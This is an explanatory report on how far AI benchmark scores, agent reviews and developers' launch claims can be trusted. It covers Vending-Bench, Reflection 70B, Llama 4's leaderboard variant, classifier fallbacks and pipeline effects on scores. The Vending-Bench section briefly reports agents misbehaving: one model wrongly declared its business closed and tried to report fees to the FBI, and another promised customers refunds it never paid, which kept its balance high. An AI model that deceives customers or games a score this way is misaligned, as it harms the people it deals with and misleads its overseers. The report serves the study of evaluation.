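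A mistake can also spoil every step after it. An agent with a 1% error rate per step would then waste about 37 of 100 steps on average, compared with one if each mistake spoiled only its own step. This happened to the Devin user who asked for a deployment that Railway doesn't allow, where every step after the first wrong assumption was wasted.

The steps in one run aren't independent either. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake on half of its tasks, and on the other half each step succeeds 98% of the time. It averages 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if every step independently had a 99% chance of success. Testers can't work out an agent's reliability on long tasks from its average on short steps alone, so they have to run long tasks.

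*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's task collection has too few long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 98% of the 82 tasks that take a human up to four minutes, so they add almost nothing to what we know about the model. The post calls for tasks that take between 16 hours and five days.

Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, built Vending-Bench to test agents on long runs of simple steps. They gave each agent a simulated vending machine, $500 and a fee of $2 a day. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock by email, wait for deliveries, fill the machine and set prices, and a run can cover months of simulated time. They ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with, which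 means the other four averaged about $2,650. A buyer who saw only one run could have concluded either that the model makes money or that it loses money.

Every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually after a small mistake such as forgetting an order or misreading a delivery date. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it arrived, so it couldn't fill the machine. It then declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such collapses and the model's limited working memory filling up.

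Andon Labs later released a version that covers a simulated year and scores the final bank balance. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, the highest result at that time. Andon Labs also reported that the model had promised customers refunds that it did not pay. Withholding refunds kept the bank balance higher, so the score rewarded conduct that would get a real business into trouble.

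### How much weight a review can bear

Hands-on reviews can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as an agent that works for a day on an impossible request. They are much worse at measuring how common those problems are. Answer.AI's review, like the Pennsylvania robot review, covers one system and has few trials of each kind. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on 20 tasks wouldn't rule out a failure rate of up to about 15%.

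Collecting reports from thousands of users doesn't solve this. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, sorted by a language model, and 121 of them describe severe harm. But nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a run without problems. The collection also doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so it can't give a failure rate.

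The choice of tasks can make an agent look better or worse. At least three of the five failed changes in Answer.AI's table involved nbdev, a programming tool that the company relies on but many programmers never use. This made the test more realistic for Answer.AI, but it may have understated how well Devin would do at a company with more conventional tools. Reviewers can reduce the problem by writing down their tasks before they see any results, or by drawing them at random from a list of recent work, as Cognition did with SWE-bench issues.

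Blinding is easier when the output is short. METR could hide who had written a change to a few lines of code, although its maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes or the style of a model. A user who works with an agent for a month knows what it is, but can still set a baseline, for example by doing a random half of the tasks without the agent and recording how long each task takes. Answer.AI didn't do this, so its review can't show how much time Devin saved or added overall.

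Reviews also take so long that developers often replace the model before the results appear. METR's study of merged code appeared in March 2026, about six months after the release of the newest model it covered. Kirgis and colleagues published their results for Claude Opus 4.8 in July 2026 and were already planning to test Opus 5 and Fable 5. By early December, Gray Swan's tracker had results for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

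When a reviewer describes a failure in enough detail, testers can check later models for it. For example, anyone can turn the Railway request into a test by giving a new agent an impossible task and checking whether it reports the problem or keeps trying. The test takes an hour instead of a month, and testers can repeat it for every release. But once developers know about the test, they can train for it, and a pass no longer shows how the agent handles other kinds of impossible requests.

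## Language models at launch: what developers' own scores are worth

Language models have hundreds of benchmarks, so a developer can launch a new model with scores on tests readers already know. Outsiders could run the same tests, but on launch day few have had access to the model. Hands-on reviews and audits take weeks or months, and by then many readers have formed an opinion from the developer's own scores.

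*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, often an outside tester. Results from the developer alone were most common on tests of agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), and rare on tests of safety (0.8%).

Launch reports also rely heavily on scores published elsewhere. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Only eight reports included a test by a third party. In 22, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other publications, and in eight they reran the rival models themselves under one set of conditions. Language models read and coded the reports, and no person has checked the coding, though the two main coding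 models agreed well on these questions.

### How a true score can mislead

A developer can give a false impression even when all the numbers it publishes are correct. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, gives several examples from large companies. Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus with scores of 84.9% on HumanEval, a coding test, and 60.1% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. It compared these with OpenAI's own March 2023 figures for GPT-4, which were 67% and 52.9%, but OpenAI had since released a better version, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find results for both. Chan doesn't accuse Anthropic of deception, and after using the models he still thought Opus was slightly better.

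Differences in prompting can also skew a comparison. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it reported a score of 88.7% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, using a prompt that had the model reason step by step before answering, while the rival models had answered without such a prompt. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's prompt in a caption but didn't make clear there that the other models had gone without it. The launch post also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Opus on the other four.

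The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and its attempts are independent. If the developer lets it try five times and counts a question as solved when at least three answers are right, the expected score is 68%. If only one of the five answers has to be right, the expected score is 99%. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model tends to get the same questions wrong every time. The 60% score is the relevant one for a user who receives one answer and can't tell whether it is right.

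The harness can change a score without anyone intending it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's LLaMA 65B had published MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% because the testers had used different harnesses. A developer whose model scored 59% on the harness that gave LLaMA 63.7% could copy the 48.8% into its table and report a ten-point lead, although its model was about five points behind when both were tested on the same harness.

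Buyers can choose the wrong model even when they compare average scores fairly. Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 65%, but code-davinci-002 was substantially better at the coding and mathematics questions. It also improved when it reasoned step by step, while PaLM often got worse. Chan reports that people now generally consider PaLM the weaker model for most uses.

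### Reflection 70B

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B. He said he had trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further to notice and correct its own mistakes. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that he claimed it was the most capable open-source model and outperformed GPT-4o on several benchmarks. The company had also run a program to check for overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

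Because Shumer had published the model's weights, outsiders could test it within days. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, found that the model performed worse than the Llama model it was supposedly based on. Shumer blamed a faulty upload that had mixed several models, and gave a few people private access to a version on a server. Artificial Analysis got better scores from that version but could not confirm which model it was testing. When new weights appeared, they performed significantly worse than the private version. Users also found signs that the public service sometimes passed their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

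About a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary published new scores along with the weights, training data and testing code. He had founded Glaive, the company that supplied the training data, and Shumer had invested a small amount in it. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives both sets of scores:

| Benchmark | Score at launch (%) | Chaudhary's rerun (%) |
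|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9 | 90.94 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 91 | 89.02 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2 | 95.22 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13 | 87.63 |

Chaudhary said that a bug in the testing code had inflated some of the scores, including those for MATH and GSM8K. He denied that the service had used Claude and apologised for launching without enough testing. Shumer acknowledged that the model had not achieved the scores he first reported.

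A reader could have questioned the GSM8K score of 99.2% on launch day without running the model. If about 5% of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly should score about 95%. To reach 99.2%, it would have to match the benchmark's wrong answer on most of the faulty problems. Contamination or a scoring error would be a more likely explanation than skill.

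The rerun did not end the dispute, because its scores were still much better than those from outside tests and Chaudhary was not a neutral tester. Sceptics noted that he could have trained a different model in the intervening month, although they had no proof that he did. The public evidence doesn't establish how much of the failure was carelessness and how much, if any, was deception. The problem became visible quickly because the weights were published. With access only to the private version, even a professional tester could report scores but couldn't identify the model that produced them.

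### Llama 4

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a real score from an outside leaderboard, LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena). People on the site compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as RoboArena does for robots. Llama 4 Maverick's advertised rating of 1417 put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

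The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) explains that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation. Meta disclosed this in the fine print, but developers could not download that version. The programmer Simon Willison, who had been impressed by the ranking, complained, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. The site changed its own policies, though Meta had not explicitly broken the rules. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it also announced that it was publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons and adding the released version to the leaderboard. That version came 32nd, according to a user's post in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

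The drop doesn't mean the released model was worse at everything. Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher quoted by VentureBeat, found the experimental version juvenile and full of emojis, and the released one "quite smart" with a reasonable tone. Voters on a chat site may reward a style that a programmer would find irritating. The rating was therefore flawed evidence for a buyer, because it came from a different model and measured appeal in conversation more than skill at work.

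Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel responded to the leaderboard accusation by saying that Meta experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the chat version was one that also did well on LMArena. An anonymous, unverified post had also alleged that Meta's managers suggested mixing benchmark questions into the training data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the mixed quality users were seeing to services that had not yet set up the models properly, and expected the fixes to take several days.

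In an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This fits what happened on LMArena, but LeCun had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His remarks don't support the separate allegation about training on test questions.

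Choosing which version to publish can also inflate a rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants Meta had tested on the site before the launch. At the time, a few companies could test many variants and withdraw the scores they didn't like. The luckiest of 27 equally good variants would typically score about two standard errors too high, so a company that publishes only its best result will usually overstate its model's quality. The real variants presumably differed in quality, and picking the best is a sensible way to develop a product. But the company should then run a new test on the winner, because its first score was partly due to luck.

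### When developers and outsiders agree

On a different kind of test, the Maverick that Meta released did about as well as the company had reported. Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own measurements on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It covered one model from each of eight developers, choosing the best one for which it had run the test itself:

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Epoch AI's standard error |
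|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI calculated

z = (reported score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error

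A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would count as a significant difference. All eight were between −1 and 1, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration was rare.

This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the test could miss small ones. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer would have to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pooling the models gives a more precise estimate. Across seven developers, the reported scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's own results, with a standard error of 1.0. This leaves out Mistral, which had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. The pooled difference is compatible with no exaggeration or with an average exaggeration of up to about 3 points.

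The sample also consists of leading models from prominent developers, so it can't show how often small start-ups get their numbers wrong, as OthersideAI did. The agreement shows only that the scores are repeatable. If a model had memorised the questions, its developer and Epoch AI would measure the same inflated score.

The agreement is due in large part to the test itself. GPQA Diamond has fixed questions and answers, and anyone with access to a model can run the test for far less than the model cost to train, so a developer who exaggerates can expect someone to notice. Claims that can't be checked with a shared test lack this protection, even when they come from the same company.

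Launch announcements often mix test scores that outsiders can check with claims that are harder to check. In June 2026, Anthropic said that its new Claude Fable 5 had the highest score among leading models on FrontierCode, a coding test that other organisations also run. Outsiders can compare that claim with their own results. Anthropic also said that the model had migrated a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, and that the job would have taken a team more than two months by hand. To check this, outsiders would need the code, a standard for judging the finished migration, and stronger evidence for the two months than an estimate.

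Organisations don't always report the same score for a model on a shared test. Reuel and colleagues identified 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of them, or 51.9%, the scores differed by more than 5%. In the broader set of all pairings of a model and a test with results from several parties, 7.2% had such a difference. Reuel and colleagues used the same threshold however noisy the test, and some of the differences come from settings, so neither figure measures dishonesty. Readers usually can't tell which settings were responsible. For example, 93.9% of all the results in the collection lacked the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

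### When outsiders can't test the model cleanly

Independent testers of Claude Fable 5 faced a new choice between measuring the model alone and measuring the mixture of models that a customer might receive. Anthropic had added classifiers, programs that screened each request for sensitive topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Through the programming interface that most testers used, Fable 5 refused them unless the tester had asked for Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

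When Fable 5 refuses a question, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes how testing companies scored these fallback answers differently. Artificial Analysis counted them, and they made up roughly 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, an average over several benchmarks. Vals AI published two sets of scores. Fable 5 came second on GPQA Diamond with 93.18% when fallback answers counted, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference comes from questions that Opus 4.8 got right, so it supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score.

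Both scores are accurate, but they suit different readers. A scientist who uses the model with the fallback can expect roughly the higher score, while one who uses it without the fallback will often get no answer. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 itself would have handled the refused questions. Using the fallback or not made almost no difference to the overall Vals Index (75.14% against 74.92%), so a reader who saw only the index would not have noticed the problem.

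On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the switch to Opus 4.8 could happen partway through a task. One of the harnesses recorded the switch in a separate log, so the testers had to search the logs to see which model had done the work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks that Opus 4.8 took over. The tasks that Opus 4.8 took over may have been harder, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the switch.

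The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it did not want to expose its private questions. Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. A private test protects against contamination only while its questions stay private, but testing a model on a developer's servers means sending the questions to the developer.

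Turning off the classifiers would give a cleaner measurement of ability, but the public can't use that version of the model. Maverick's rating was useless to Willison for the same reason. Anthropic could also make the published scores out of date at any time by adjusting the classifiers. The problem persisted in later versions. In September 2026, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. A fallback model had helped on 23 of the 267 tasks, and when Vals AI counted those as failures, the score fell to 79.03%.

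Developers also decide who can test a model before launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) could publish its results for Fable 5 on the day of release because it had evaluated the model for Anthropic beforehand. That doesn't make the results wrong.

### When the test changes

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which debuted in fourth place on version 4 of the Intelligence Index. About a week later, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4 with version 5, and the model fell to ninth (Pearl, 2026, *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*), although Moonshot had not changed it.

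One possible explanation is that Kimi K3.1 Pro was better prepared for the old questions than for new ones. The new index relies more on questions or answers that developers can't see. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests, and the five private ones carry 60% of the weight. If developers had trained their models on public questions, deliberately or not, the change should hurt the models that had benefited most from it.

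The new tests also measure different things, so a model could fall in the ranking without any contamination. Suppose one model scores 70 in coding and 40 in science, while a rival scores 60 and 55. The first model leads 60 to 58.3 if coding counts twice as much as science, but trails 55 to 57.5 if both count equally. In version 5, science makes up a quarter of the index. Pearl quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who said that Chinese developers he had spoken to had not prioritized mathematics and science.

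A fall in rank doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Comparing public and private tests within one subject would help. The coding section contains the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked first, and the private FrontierCode 2.0. A poor result on FrontierCode would be consistent with preparation for public tests, but it could also arise because the two tests require somewhat different skills. New questions written to match an old test would give a clearer answer, as they did for GSM8K.

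Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond, the benchmark on which Epoch AI found such close agreement, among its legacy tests. It is therefore being used less to compare the newest models, and the accuracy of developers' own scores on its replacements needs a separate check.

### One model, many pipelines

Even with full access and a stable benchmark, an outside tester has to choose settings. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, showed in September how much these can matter. They audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions, using ten language models. They describe the score S of a model m as the result of five stages:

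S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

A benchmark score depends on the set of questions (D) and on the steps that turn them into prompts (P), run the model (I), find and score its answers (E), and combine the results (A). A change to any of these can alter the score even if the model stays the same.

In RedSage-Bench, the software cut off models' output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut it off before it answered. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before scoring raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. A reader who saw only the original score would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about cybersecurity.

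The audit found 15 such kinds of failure. Some came from how software picks an answer out of a longer text, and others from how testers combine scores or whether they count unreadable answers. A model that gives 40 readable answers to 100 questions, 36 of them right, scores 90% on the readable answers but 36% on all the questions. Vals AI also had to decide whether to count Fable 5's refusals.

Failures as large as Qwen3.6's were unusual. The line-break problem affected one of the ten models. Using a different program to find the answers changed one score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the affected models was 1.3 points. Smaller changes were still enough to reorder the models. When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks with a common harness, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. A company that picked a specialised security model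 from a leaderboard might have picked a different one if the testers had used other settings.

The common harness is not a neutral standard either. It uses a language model to judge answers, and Berriche and colleagues present it as a tool for finding problems and do not claim that its settings are always right. The effects may also be larger or smaller outside cybersecurity.

### When silence is informative

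Chan suspected that OpenAI had left out four benchmarks because GPT-4o did badly on them. Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, present versions of a formal argument for this kind of suspicion.

Suppose five developers have models that would score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a shared test, and buyers value each model by the score they expect. If every developer stays silent, buyers expect the average, 70, so the developers with 80 and 90 gain by publishing their scores. Buyers then expect an average of 60 from the remaining three, so the developer with 70 publishes. The average of the last two is 55, so the developer with 60 publishes too. Only the developer with 50 has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can infer its score from its silence.

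The argument needs several premises, and they hold much better for an established test than for a new kind of model:

| Premise | GPQA Diamond | No shared test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the score | It can run the test before launch | There is no agreed score to know |
| Publishing proof is cheap | Running the questions costs little | Somebody must first build a test, perhaps with robots or laboratory experiments |
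| Buyers can verify the score | Anyone with access can repeat the test | Outsiders may lack the tasks, equipment or reference answers |
| Buyers know that the developer could publish | Readers expect standard scores at launch | Readers don't know which private tests the developer ran |
| Buyers agree on what is better | A higher score is better | Buyers may want different qualities |

If proving a model's quality is expensive, buyers learn less from a developer's silence. Suppose that publishing a score costs a developer as much as it would gain from 12 extra points. The developers whose models score 80 and 90 still publish. The developer whose model scores 70 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with a net value of 58, and buyers assume that a silent developer's model is worth 60, the average for the silent group. Buyers can no longer tell whether a silent developer's model is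 worth 50, 60 or 70.

Buyers also learn less from a developer's silence if they don't know whether the developer has a score. Suppose publishing is free, but half of the developers at each level never ran the test. Those that ran it and got 50 or 60 can stay silent and look the same as those that didn't. Buyers will expect a score of about 66 from a silent developer, so a developer with 60 is better off saying nothing. In a new field, where nobody expects a particular test, many honest developers will be silent because they have nothing to report.

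Buyers must also draw the right conclusion when a developer leaves something out, and they may not. Türkoğlu found that only 12 of the 40 launch reports gave the computing power used for training, and only two described the training data fully enough for others to rebuild the mixture. Commercial secrecy may explain some of these gaps. Türkoğlu also points out that a claim marked as untested looks weaker than one made without comment. If readers react this way, a developer that admits a gap loses more than one that ignores it, which is the opposite of what follows from Grossman and Milgrom's argument.

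Verification matters most, because without it any developer can claim to have the best model. A demonstration video does little to prevent this. If a robot succeeds in one of ten attempts on average, its developer has about a 90% chance of filming at least one success in 22 attempts, and that video may look the same as one of a robot that succeeds every time.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show what can happen to a market when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose that half of the robot models on sale are worth $100,000 to a factory and half are worth $20,000. Developers of the good models need at least $70,000 to cover their costs, and developers of the bad ones need $10,000. A factory that can't tell the models apart will pay no more than their average value, $60,000. The developers of good models therefore leave the market,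 and once the factory realises that only bad models remain, the price falls to at most $20,000. The factory would have paid $80,000 for a good model, but no developer could prove that it had one.

Real markets for AI models are less bleak, because buyers can often try a model before committing, and large developers have reputations to protect. Akerlof discussed guarantees and brand names as remedies. A developer can also let outsiders test its model, which is riskier if its claims are false. Shumer took that risk with Reflection 70B, and testers contradicted his claims within days.

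Chan recommends that buyers keep a set of their own problems that current models can't solve and try each new model on them. This works even when no shared benchmark exists. But it takes time, and most buyers keep the results to themselves, so the next buyer has to start again.
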